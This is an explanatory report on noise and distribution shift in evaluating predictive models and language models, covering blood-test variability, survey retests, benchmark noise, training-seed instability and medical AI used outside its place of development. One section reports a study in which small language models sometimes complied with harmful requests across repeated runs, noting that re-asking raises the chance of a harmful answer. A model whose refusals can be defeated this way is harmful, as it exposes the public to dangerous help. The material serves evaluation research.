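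Separating analytical from biological variation also shows which kind of repetition is worth doing. Testing the same tube three times would lower the total CV for white cells only from 11.3% to 11.2%, because nearly all the variation is biological. For calcium, which has an analytical CV of 3% and a biological CV of 1.8%, it would lower the total from 3.5% to 2.5%.

This variation can change a computer's interpretation of a patient's data. Campagner and colleagues quote a 1997 study in which a program interpreted electrocardiograms recorded one minute apart. In 4 of 10 cases, the two interpretations differed grossly.

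### A simulated second blood sample

Campagner and colleagues wanted to know how much within-individual variability harms learned models in general. They began with theory, adding a fourth term for individual variation to a standard three-part split of a model's error, which is similar to the split into noise, bias and variance. The new term is the difference between the model's average error over all the readings a patient could have given and its error on the one reading that was recorded.

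Their experiment used the records of 1,422 patients who came to an emergency department in Milan between February and May 2020 and had a COVID-19 test. The models predicted the test result from routine blood values, age and sex. The researchers tried seven common types of model, including logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines, all with nearly default settings. They trained each one on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this 100 times with different divisions of the data.

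The researchers ran each test twice. The first run used the blood values on record. For the second, they added a random amount to every value to imitate a second blood sample from the same patient. They drew each amount from a normal distribution whose spread depended on the coefficient of variation of that blood test.

All seven models did significantly worse on the altered values. On the recorded values, the best AUROC was 0.87, from the random forest and a closely related model, and the best accuracy was 80%. On the altered values, the support vector machine had both the best AUROC, 0.69, and the best accuracy, 50%. Its AUROC fell by 0.12, while the AUROC of the two forest models fell by at least 0.18. An accuracy of 50% is useless here because 53% of the patients had COVID-19, so calling every patient positive would have been more accurate.

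The researchers then made 100 altered copies of each training patient's data and trained two of the model types on the copies. Gradient boosting, one of the two, reached an AUROC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 79% on altered test values. A modified forest that represents each patient as a range of possible values did equally well.

### How far to trust the COVID-19 result

A fall from 0.87 to 0.69 is surprisingly large when most of the blood values changed by a few per cent, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would occur with real patients.

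The recorded values already contain individual variation. A recorded white cell count is the patient's usual count plus that day's deviation, and the simulation adds a second deviation. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.9 around the usual count, the simulated values have one of about 1.3. Real second samples would again have 0.9, so a model should do as well on them, on average, as on the first samples if the patients' health hasn't changed. The original 0.87 already includes the harm from one deviation. A real repeat would instead show how many patients get a different diagnosis the second time.

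The fourth term in the theory has the same limitation. For patients the model has never seen, the recorded reading is a fair draw from their range of possible readings, so the term averages zero. It can be positive only to the extent that the model has fitted chance variation in its training readings.

The simulated noise also depends on the diagnosis. The biological CV for white cells is 11.1% in patients without COVID-19 and 3.3% in patients with it. For neutrophils, one type of white cell, it is 14.6% and 1.4%. The figures for patients without COVID-19 come from healthy people, although these patients were ill enough to go to an emergency department. Disease may change how much blood values vary. But the training copies had the same pattern as the test copies, so some of the recovery to 0.86 may come from models learning how the simulation worked. The biological CV of 52% given for the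 liver enzyme AST in COVID-19 patients also looks like a misprint, because it is more than five times the next-highest value for these patients. AST is among the most informative tests for this diagnosis.

The printed formula may also have produced noise of the wrong size. Drawing random values for many blood tests at once requires a covariance matrix, whose diagonal should hold variances, or squared standard deviations. Campagner and colleagues put the CV multiplied by the value there, which is a standard deviation. For calcium, with a mean of 2.20, the noise should have a standard deviation of 0.077. If the program used 0.077 as a variance, the standard deviation became √0.077, or 0.28, which is larger than the standard deviation of 0.17 between patients. For the enzyme LDH, with a mean of 333, the same error would have reduced the standard deviation of the noise from about 20 to 4.5.

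The researchers checked that their noise left the overall distribution of values about the same, but only for white cells, lymphocytes, neutrophils and AST. All four have typical values well above 1, where the error in the formula would have little effect, so the check could not have caught the problem with calcium. The formula may be wrong only in the paper and correct in the code, but someone would have to read the code to find out.

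A longer version by Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2023), also called *Everything is Varied*, does not remove these doubts because it isn't an independent replication. It uses the same patients and simulated noise, and it prints the same formula. According to this version, the CVs for COVID-19 patients come from the blood tests of 1,104 people during hospital stays of up to 31 days. These records would allow a better experiment, in which the models diagnose the same patient from two real samples taken close together.

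The experiment is still useful as a stress test. It suggests that standard models can rely on fine details of blood values that small changes destroy, and that training on altered copies stops them from doing so. It is weak evidence about how much worse these models would perform in a hospital.

### People who contradict themselves

An outcome can vary within the same person, just as an input can. Park, Zou and colleagues measured this for opinions in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games. On 150 survey questions, their new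 answers matched their old ones 79.5% of the time, so they changed about one answer in five.

The researchers tested how well a language model could stand in for a particular person. They gave it information about one participant, withheld that participant's answers to the test questions, and asked it to answer them as the participant would. They have since revised the study, which now uses Claude Opus 5.5 for these simulations. They also fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions.

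| Source of the predicted answers | Match with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

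The best simulation from Claude falls 27 points short of a perfect score, but the retest in the last row of the table shows that it is only about 7 points less consistent with a person than that person is with themselves. The retest also makes the demographic simulation's failure clearer, because it shows that there was a lot to predict about individuals and that the simulation predicted hardly any of it.

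However, a program could be right more than 79.5% of the time. If people give their usual answer to each yes-or-no question 88% of the time, their answers in two interviews will agree about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a program that always predicts the usual answer will be right 88% of the time. If people are instead certain about 59% of the questions and toss a coin for the others, their answers will agree about 79.5% of the time, and no program can do better than that. For yes-or-no questions, the ceiling could therefore be anywhere from about 80% to 88%, and two interviews per person aren't enough to determine where. Further repeats would narrow the range.

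Evaluators can also correct a correlation for inconsistency. The usual method, Charles Spearman's, divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the correlation between its repeated measurements. On questions with ordered answers, participants' answers correlated 0.76 with their own answers two weeks later and 0.64 with those of the best simulation. If the simulation repeated itself perfectly, the corrected value would be 0.64/√0.76, or 0.73. Park and colleagues allow for the simulation's own small inconsistency and get 0.74. A good part of the gap between 0.64 and 1 therefore comes from the participants' inconsistency.

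People are more consistent on some measures than on others. Participants' personality scores correlated 0.95 between the two sessions, so the simulation's 0.86 leaves room for improvement. In the economic games, their own choices differed between sessions by an average of 0.21, and the demographic simulation's error was 0.27. Adding interviews and surveys raised that error slightly, to 0.29. Without the second session, an evaluator might have attributed all of this error to the model.

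A two-week retest measures noise imperfectly. Some participants may have changed their minds, which makes people look less consistent than they are, and some may have remembered their earlier answers, which makes people look more consistent.

The same arithmetic applies to people who label training data or grade a model's answers. If a grader repeats their own yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, about 5% of their verdicts differ from the one they would usually give. The occupation coders in Gruber and colleagues' example showed how much specialists disagree with each other. Giving each coder some cases twice, without telling them, would also show how much they disagree with themselves. That inconsistency adds uncertainty to any score that depends on their labels.

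### Variation between questions and within them

Language models are easier to retest than people. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that humans can't completely forget what they thought the first time, whereas a model can answer the same question a thousand times from a fresh start. An evaluator can therefore measure separately the two kinds of variation that NIST distinguishes, between questions and within each question. Wang calls them *data noise* and *prediction noise*. They add up:

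total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a test has two questions, and a model gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

- The average success rate is 0.7, and each question's rate lies 0.2 from it. The variance between questions is 0.2² = 0.04.
- A result that is 1 with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). That is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, so the average variance within a question is 0.17.
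- The total is 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21.

This is also 0.7 × 0.3, the variance of a single coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The variance within questions is the average of p − p². The variance between questions is the average of p², minus the square of the average p. When we add them, the average of p² cancels, leaving the average p minus the square of the average p. For right-or-wrong scores, then, the total depends only on the average success rate, and two models with the same rate can differ only in how the total splits within and between questions.

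The split determines what repetition can achieve. If an evaluator uses N questions and asks each one K times, then

(standard error of the score)² = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / N

With 100 questions like the two above, asking each question once gives a standard error of 4.6 points, and asking each ten times gives 2.4 points. Only adding questions can bring it below 2 points. The evaluator can ignore data noise only if these are the only questions of interest, as with a fixed list of requests that a model must refuse.

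Developers can make a model more repeatable by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word. At temperature 0, the model always takes the word it rates most probable. Wang compared many models on a benchmark about reading computer code and found more data noise than prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2 and the reverse at 0.8, with about the same total noise. A model that got a question right half the time at a high temperature will tend to get it always right or always wrong at a low one. The evaluator then sees the same score on every run, but that score is no better an estimate of how the model would do on other questions.

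Repetition helps most when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions, because hard questions tend to be hard for both and much of the data noise cancels. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of a benchmark's 164 programming problems. Two models' scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator treats the scores as independent, but 2 to 4 points can be enough if the evaluator compares the models problem by problem and averages over repeated answers. On most of the benchmarks Wang examined, prediction noise was the larger part of the variance in such paired comparisons.

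Evaluators who only repeat the same test can still mistake chance for a real difference between models. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test always gives the same result. But a different choice of questions would typically change the number of right answers by about 5, so a lead of 2 isn't good evidence that the second model is better. Wang therefore criticises benchmark reports that base their error bars only on repeated runs. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and prediction noise may be a smaller or larger part of the total noise in tests of refusal.

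### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how refusals vary from run to run. The study put 876 harmful requests to four small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that start the computer's random choices) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

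Across all 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label, depending on the model. Temperature made a large difference. In the table, the middle column averages the four models. The last column covers only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a different grader, and gives the share of requests for which one run agreed with the majority of the five runs at that temperature.

| Temperature | Requests whose label changed within five runs | One run agrees with the majority |
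|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 90.3% |

When Larsen pooled results across temperatures, a single run of Llama agreed with the majority of all 20 runs for 92.5% of requests. Three runs agreed with it for 95.1% and ten runs for 97.8%. These figures are slightly too high because the smaller samples came from the same 20 answers that defined the majority.

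A majority is also a strange standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies 3 times, the majority label is a refusal, and each run in which it complies counts as a misclassification. Yet those runs correctly show that the model sometimes helps. The evaluator should report that the model complied in 15% of runs, because a user who wants the harmful answer can ask again and would have an 80% chance of getting it within ten tries (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

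Larsen looked at this risk for the 454 combinations of model and request, out of 3,504, in which the model had complied at least once. The median number of tries a user would need was 2, so in half of these cases the model complied at least half the time, and a single run would often have found the problem. Repeated runs matter most for the other half, where the model complied less often.

Some of the changes in label came from the grader rather than the models, a kind of error that laboratories call analytical variation. At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer each time, but rounding in parallel computation can still alter it. Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the requests, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Even when all five answers were identical, the grader, which ran at its default temperature, sometimes labeled them differently. This happened for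 1 of 643 Llama requests and 9 of 154 Qwen requests.

The boundary between refusal and partial help caused more of the changes than the boundary between partial help and compliance. The average share of requests with changing labels over the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted it as compliance. Llama's labels changed most on subjects where it is least clear what counts as harm. Nearly nine in ten of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

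Variation between runs affects the model's overall refusal rate much less than the verdict on any one request. Suppose the verdict is a coin toss for a tenth of the 876 requests and never changes for the rest. The refusal rate from a single run will then have a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.25 / 876), or about half a percentage point, for this set of requests. One run of each model could therefore be enough to compare two models' refusal rates, but a developer who wants a list of the requests that get through would need repeated runs.

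The models in the study have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026 probably have, and Larsen used plainly worded requests rather than attempts to trick the model. Larger models may answer more consistently, or they may give inconsistent answers to different requests. The method is easy to apply to them because it only requires repeating each request.

### Retraining on the same data

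Asking the same model again does not show how much its behaviour depends on chance in training. Developers usually start a neural network from random internal numbers and show it the examples in random order, so two networks can differ even if they learned from the same data. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, studied how much this changes the predictions for a single patient. They trained each type of model 100 times, had every version predict the risk of the same 10,000 test cases, and recorded the range containing the middle 95% of the predictions for each case.

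A simulation with known true risks first used a new training set of 500 cases for each version of a model. For cases with a true risk between 40% and 50%, predictions covered a range of 26 percentage points for logistic regression, 39 for a neural network with one hidden layer, and 49 for a network with two. A patient could receive very different risk estimates depending on which version the hospital installed. An ordinary test would not have revealed these differences, because average accuracy was between 72% and 74% for all the model types and hardly changed from one version to the next.

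With 5,000 training cases, the range shrank to 8 points for logistic regression and 13 to 15 points for the networks. Hospitals can therefore make predictions more stable by using more data or a simpler model. They can also average the predictions of several versions of the model, which reduces variance, as in the example of the recovery scores.

Miller and Blume then held the training data fixed and varied only the random seed. With 500 training cases, the ranges for the two networks were 11 and 14 points. These are less than a third of the 39 and 49 points above, although they describe the effect as comparable to that of resampling the data. A 14-point difference in a patient's estimated risk is still too large to ignore, especially since it has nothing to do with the patient.

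An unstable estimate doesn't always lead to an unstable decision. Miller and Blume measure how unstable a decision is by the share of pairs of model versions that disagree on whether a patient is above the threshold for treatment. If 30 of 100 versions put the patient above it, about 42% of the pairs disagree. They applied this measure to records from a large trial of heart attack treatments and set the threshold near 7%, the share of patients who died within 30 days. The networks' predictions varied most for patients at high risk, but many of those predictions were well above the threshold in every version, so the decision would not have changed. Only patients near the threshold had a real chance of getting a different decision from a different version.

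Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found the same contrast between averages and individual cases in image recognition. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on a standard set of small photographs, changing only the seed. With the longest training, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves to check whether a developer could get a better model by training many times and keeping the best version. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with those particular images.

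Jordan estimated that the variance of the runs' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on unlimited new images of the same sort, was about 20 times smaller than the variance of their test scores. The runs were almost equally accurate overall, but they disagreed about individual images. For example, 36% of the runs classified one image correctly and 61% classified another correctly, and whether a run got the first right had almost no bearing on whether it got the second right. If errors are independent in this way, the within-question formula predicts how much test scores should vary between runs. It predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149.

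This weakens the case for retraining many times if a developer cares only about average accuracy, because one run is about as good as another. But Jordan found that this is true only when the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. When the distribution shifted, the runs also differed in their true accuracy, so versions that look equally good on the old population may perform differently on a new one.

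## The case for measuring the shift between development and deployment

Repeating a test makes its score more precise, but only for the population that the test cases came from. A model's error rate is an average over cases, so it depends on how common each kind of case is:

error = Σ P(x) × e(x)

A model's overall error rate can change between development and deployment because the mix of cases changes, even if its error rate on each kind of case stays the same. For example, a model might err on 5% of young patients and 30% of old ones. In the hospital that developed it, 90% of patients are young, so its overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. In a clinic that adopts it, where only 40% of patients are young, the rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.

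To foresee the problem, the clinic needed to count its own old patients. Studying the training data would have shown only that it included few old people, and repeating the test would just have made the 7.5% figure more precise. A score holds only for the distribution that produced it, so an evaluation has to state how much the data in deployment differ from that distribution. This information is also easy to get, because the clinic can list its patients' ages today, whereas the correct answers needed to check the model's predictions may take a year to arrive.

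### Five ways to measure one shift

The table gives the values of four common measures for this example, with the two extremes for comparison.

| Measure | No shift | 90% young in development, 40% in use | All young in development, all old in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0 | 1.30 | infinite |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, squared | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Best accuracy at telling the two populations apart | 50% | 75% | 100% |
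| Effective sample size after weighting | 100% | 26% | 0% |

The table omits the oldest method, the *two-sample test*, because its result depends on how many people the evaluator samples. The test calculates how often two random samples from a single population would differ at least as much as the two observed samples do. If nine of ten sampled patients are young in one place and four of ten in the other, that probability is 5.7%, so the evaluator would not report a shift by the usual 5% standard. With 100,000 patients from each place, a change from 90% to 89% young would be highly significant, though it would affect very few people. The test can detect a shift, but the evaluator has to measure its size separately.

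Banks have long used the *population stability index*, or PSI, to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people whose records went into a credit score. It compares the share of each category in development, p, with its share in use, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

For the two age groups, this is 0.5 × ln(0.9/0.4) + (−0.5) × ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.405 + 0.896, or about 1.30. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 means action is needed. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead.

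Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these limits have no statistical basis, because chance alone produces larger values when samples are small or there are many categories. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the sample sizes, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of categories. With ten categories and 100 people from each place, the average PSI is about 0.18 even without any shift, which counts as a moderate change under the rule of thumb. With two categories and 10,000 people from each place, a PSI above 0.0008 is statistically significant.

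Small categories also cause problems. One that grows from 0.5% to 8% of cases adds 0.21 to the index. If a category is missing from one of the samples, the index becomes infinite, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite in this case. Analysts also tend to calculate the PSI for one variable at a time, so they can miss changes in how variables combine. Suppose the development data contain only young men and old women, in equal numbers, and the clinic sees only young women and old men, also in equal numbers. The index is zero for both age and sex, even though no combination of age and sex appears in both groups.

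*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, doesn't need categories. The evaluator chooses a function that scores how similar any two cases are, then compares the average similarity within each population with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = (average within development) + (average within use) − 2 × (average between the two)

If two patients score 1 when they belong to the same age group and 0 otherwise, the averages are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.42, so MMD² is 0.50. For images or text, the similarity score usually falls gradually as two cases become less alike. The choice of similarity function determines which differences affect MMD. A function that compares only the average colour of two photographs will miss blur from a new camera. MMD values from different similarity functions are not comparable. The name comes from an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the two populations'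 averages over a certain class of functions.

Evaluators can also mix equal numbers of cases from development and use, then train a classifier to tell which place each case came from. If it sees only the age groups, its best strategy is to guess "development" for the young and "use" for the old. It will then classify 90% of the development cases and 60% of the use cases correctly, for an average of 75%. Such a classifier can detect differences in combinations of variables that the one-variable index misses. But accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier is weak, and accuracy near 100% may come from a trivial difference, such as how each hospital writes dates.

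*Importance weights* correct the test score for the shift. Each development case gets the weight q/p, so a young patient counts as 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 of a case and an old one as 0.6/0.1 = 6. In a test of 1,000 development patients, the 900 young ones then count as 400 and the 100 old ones as 600, the same proportions as in the clinic. The weighted error rate is 20%, which is the correct rate for the clinic.

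The price is precision, since more than half of the estimate now depends on 100 people. A standard formula expresses this as an *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for the 1,000 patients is 1,000² / 3,778, or about 265, 26% of the original number. The standard error of the estimated 20% is about 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 points for a test of 1,000 patients from the clinic itself. Evaluators also have to estimate the weights. *WATCH* (2025), which presents a method for monitoring models in use, describes shifts that look harmful at first because there are too few new cases to estimate the weights well, but become harmless once enough cases have arrived.

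Weighting also assumes that old patients in the clinic are like old patients in the hospital. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) formally states the condition that P(Y|X) must be the same in both places. None of the measures in the table can detect a violation of this condition, called a concept shift, because they use only the inputs.

### A limit on the error in a new place

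A theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues shows what a measurement of the inputs leaves open. It puts an upper limit on a model's error in the place of use, or *target*, in terms of its error in the place of development, or *source*:

error in target ≤ error in source + ½d + λ

In symbols, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S,T) + λ, where h is the model and S and T are the two distributions. The theorem concerns a whole family of models, such as all straight-line boundaries. For any two models in the family, one can count how often they disagree with each other in the source and in the target. The largest difference between those two frequencies, over all pairs, is ½d. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) defines the last term as the smallest total error that any single model in the family could have in the two places together:

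λ = min over h′ of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

In the running example, let the family be all the yes-or-no rules that use only the patient's age group, and suppose that no such rule does better than 5% error for the young and 30% for the old. Two rules that differ only in what they predict for the young disagree about 90% of patients in the hospital and 40% in the clinic, so ½d is 0.5. (The best classifier's 75% gives the same number, since 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.) The best rule has 7.5% error in the hospital and 20% in the clinic, so λ is 27.5%. The theorem therefore guarantees that its error in the clinic is at most 7.5 + 50 + 27.5 = 85%, which is useless as a forecast here because the actual error is 20%.

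The bound is useful because it shows what an evaluator has to assume. An ordinary test measures the first term. Estimating the second requires only unlabeled cases from the source and the target, and researchers often approximate it with a classifier that tells the two apart, as *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains. But λ includes a model's error on the target, which nobody can calculate without the right answers for target cases.

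As an extreme case, suppose that the hospital and the clinic have exactly the same mix of patients, but the clinic's database uses 1 for "healthy" and 0 for "ill", while the hospital's uses the reverse. A model with an error of 5% in the hospital will have an error of 95% against the clinic's records. The inputs have not shifted, so d is zero, but λ is 100% because whatever a rule gets right in one place it gets wrong in the other.

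Researchers usually assume that λ is tiny, but their own methods sometimes increase it. One popular method trains a network to represent source and target cases in the same way, which reduces the measured distance between them. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which λ was much higher with this method's representation than with that of an ordinary pre-trained network. An evaluator who measured only the distance would have concluded that the method helped.

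An evaluator has good reason to collect some labels from the target, which would make it possible to measure the model's error there directly, without the theorem.

### Medical AI outside its place of development

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) is the broadest comparison of medical AI inside and outside its place of development. It covers 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, of systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. Most of these systems read images such as scans. In each study, AI and clinicians judged the same cases. The paper groups the studies by whether the patients came from the country or city where developers built the system.

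| | AI | Clinicians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% | < 0.001 |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |

The systems' average accuracy was 8.8 points lower elsewhere, while the clinicians' was only 1 point lower. If the cases elsewhere had simply been harder, the clinicians would probably have done much worse too, so a shift in the data is a plausible explanation.

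Other explanations are possible, however. The table compares different systems, not the same systems in two places, and the studies span more than two decades and many diseases. The systems that researchers tested abroad may have been weaker to begin with. A P value of 0.45 also doesn't prove that AI and clinicians were equally good elsewhere. The clinicians' published average accuracy across all studies was 77.8%, which is higher than in either row of the table. The average for two groups combined must lie between their separate averages, so either some studies belong to neither group or one of the figures is wrong.

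Chen, Li and Lin warn that where specialists are few and overworked, a system may match the local clinicians without being good enough. Evaluators should therefore report the system's accuracy in the new place as well as how it compares with the clinicians there.

### Eye screening in northern India

Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening programmes look for this damage in photographs of the eye. Public clinics in poorer countries often use cheap cameras and don't dilate patients' pupils, which makes the photographs worse. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a fall of about 20% in the proportion of usable images when field workers use handheld cameras on undilated pupils.

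Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested commercial products under real-world conditions before choosing one. They invited five companies. One declined, and a product with US approval dropped out after early results showed too many false alarms. The other three examined photographs of 500 eyes from 250 people with diabetes in and around Chandigarh. One product flagged 446 of the eyes, whereas a human grader found disease in 133.

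*Specificity*, the share of healthy eyes that a product correctly cleared, ranged from 14% to 96%. *Sensitivity*, the share of diseased eyes that it caught, ranged from 60% to 80% according to the paper's abstract, but from 60% to 98% according to its discussion. The 98% figure fits the counts for the product that flagged nearly everything. The best product overall had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. For comparison, the US regulator required a sensitivity of 85% in the main trial of an earlier product.

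The company then spent four months retraining this product, and a health centre in another district used it on 343 patients. Duggal and colleagues report that its sensitivity rose to 99.6% and its specificity fell to 64.7%. They attribute the rise to the retraining and the fall partly to cataracts. But human graders found disease in 189 eyes, and the product flagged only 124. With a sensitivity of 99.6%, it would have flagged at least 188. The counts fit almost perfectly if the two percentages were swapped. A sensitivity of 64.7% would mean 122 eyes correctly flagged, and a specificity of 99.6% would add about two false alarms, for a total of about 124. In that case, the retrained product still missed about a third of the diseased eyes, as it had before.

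The product also accepted photographs that it should have rejected. It accepted 682 of the 686 eyes, although human graders found 50 ungradable, 21 of them because of cataracts.

In an opinion piece, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) describes the study by Duggal and colleagues as showing that one algorithm's sensitivity fell from a validated 87% to 60–80% in India. The study did not measure such a drop. Duggal and colleagues tested several products and did not compare any of them with its results on the data it was developed on, so their study does not show how much the change of setting reduced accuracy.

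All three products analysed photographs of the same patients from the same camera, yet one cleared 96% of healthy eyes and another cleared 14%. A few months of local testing identified the better product, which no description of the clinic's patients would have done. The researchers also reduced the shift by changing the setting. Poor lighting and power problems had made 26% of the photographs ungradable, and after measures such as sealing the windows to darken the examination rooms, more than 95% were usable.

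### Shifts in what users ask

Language models constantly get new users and new requests. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with a framework they call LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024, and kept the first message and answer from about 479,000 English conversations. They divided these in three ways: into twelve successive periods they call months, into eight groups of users based on how early they had joined and how much they wrote, and into nine locations such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

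They built 192 pairs of training and test conditions from these, for instance training on the first months and testing on a later one. They fine-tuned three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, making 81 models. For each test condition, they also fine-tuned a rival model on prompts like those in the test. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

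They measured the shift in four ways. *MAUVE* compares how two sets of texts are distributed in a model's internal representation of meaning. It ranges from near 0 for very different sets to 1 for identical ones. The *Δ-score* estimates how typical a new prompt is of the old ones, with 0.5 meaning no shift. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model trained on the old prompts predicts the new ones, and *BLEU* counts shared words and phrases. The table shows two of these measures and the results of the contests, averaged over the three base models.

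| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Δ-score | Lost to rival | Beat rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | – | – | – |

Prompts do shift. The researchers read 90 pairs of prompts and found that later ones were longer and had more detailed instructions, and that heavy users often reused templates. MAUVE, the Δ-score and BLEU all detected these shifts. Perplexity hardly did, perhaps because the models' original training had included so much text that few prompts were unlike it. An evaluator who relied on perplexity alone would have concluded that user groups differed no more than random samples.

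The effect on performance is harder to judge. Seegmiller and Preum describe an average loss rate of 73% as a large drop in performance, but that figure is the share of contests lost, and a model can lose most contests to one that is only slightly better. For shifts over time, the gap is small. Excluding ties, the older model lost about 54% of the contests, whereas two equal models would each lose 50%.

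For user groups, the corresponding figure is 98%, which is surprisingly high for two models with the same base and the same amount of training on requests to the same service. The researchers measured the shift between random samples, but they give no loss rate for two models trained on random samples, so we can't tell how much of the 98% comes from the prompts. WildChat's answers came from several OpenAI models, so the quality of the training answers may also have differed between the groups. The study is good evidence that the mix of prompts changes and weaker evidence about how much this harms users. Developers can test for harm more directly by having a new model answer recent recorded conversations before they release it.

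### Large harmless shifts and small harmful ones

Many people assume that a larger shift does more damage. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Distributional shift*, a handbook entry, state it as a general rule. Within each of their three divisions, Seegmiller and Preum found some support for it. Losses grew as the gap in time widened, and a model trained on prompts from Tokyo did better than most on prompts from California, which were unusually similar. Across the divisions, the rule fails. User groups had the smallest shift by MAUVE and lost almost twice as often as models separated by time. (This comparison is not quite fair, because the rivals in the tests over time had also trained on many of the older months.)

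The two age groups illustrate the critics' point. If the model erred on 10% of young and 10% of old patients, its error would stay at 10% after the move to the clinic, even with a stability index of 1.30. Another model might err on 4% of ordinary patients and on every patient with a rare implant. If patients with the implant rose from 1% to 4% of the total, the index would be only 0.04, which is negligible by the rule of thumb, but the error would rise from 5.0% to 7.8%.

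As long as P(Y|X) stays the same, the change in error is

change in error = Σ (q − p) × e(x)

For two groups, this is the change in one group's share times the difference between the groups' error rates, or 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points in the original example. A measure of shift gives only the first factor, the change in share. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) gives a similar result for settings where many small changes also alter the relation between inputs and outcome. The added error is roughly the strength of the shift times the sensitivity of the prediction. Sensitivity is greater when the recorded inputs leave more of the outcome unexplained, because an unrecorded cause, like smoking in the recovery-score example, can also become more or less common.

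Real data also contain large shifts that do little harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied models that make predictions from tables of data. On four datasets, every standard detector they tried, including MMD, reliably detected the shift, although the models' accuracy fell by less than the researchers' threshold for harm. A hospital that acted on every such alarm would waste time, and its staff might start to ignore them.

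*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 real prediction tasks, each with a shift such as a change of region, school or type of insurance. A well-tuned standard model lost between 1.25 points of accuracy, when predicting income in a different region, and 34.49 points, when predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer their next question correctly. The study included only tasks where accuracy fell measurably, so it can't show how often shifts are harmless. A model's accuracy before the shift and the change in how common the outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. Measuring that change requires labels, so an evaluator who looks only at inputs can't see it.

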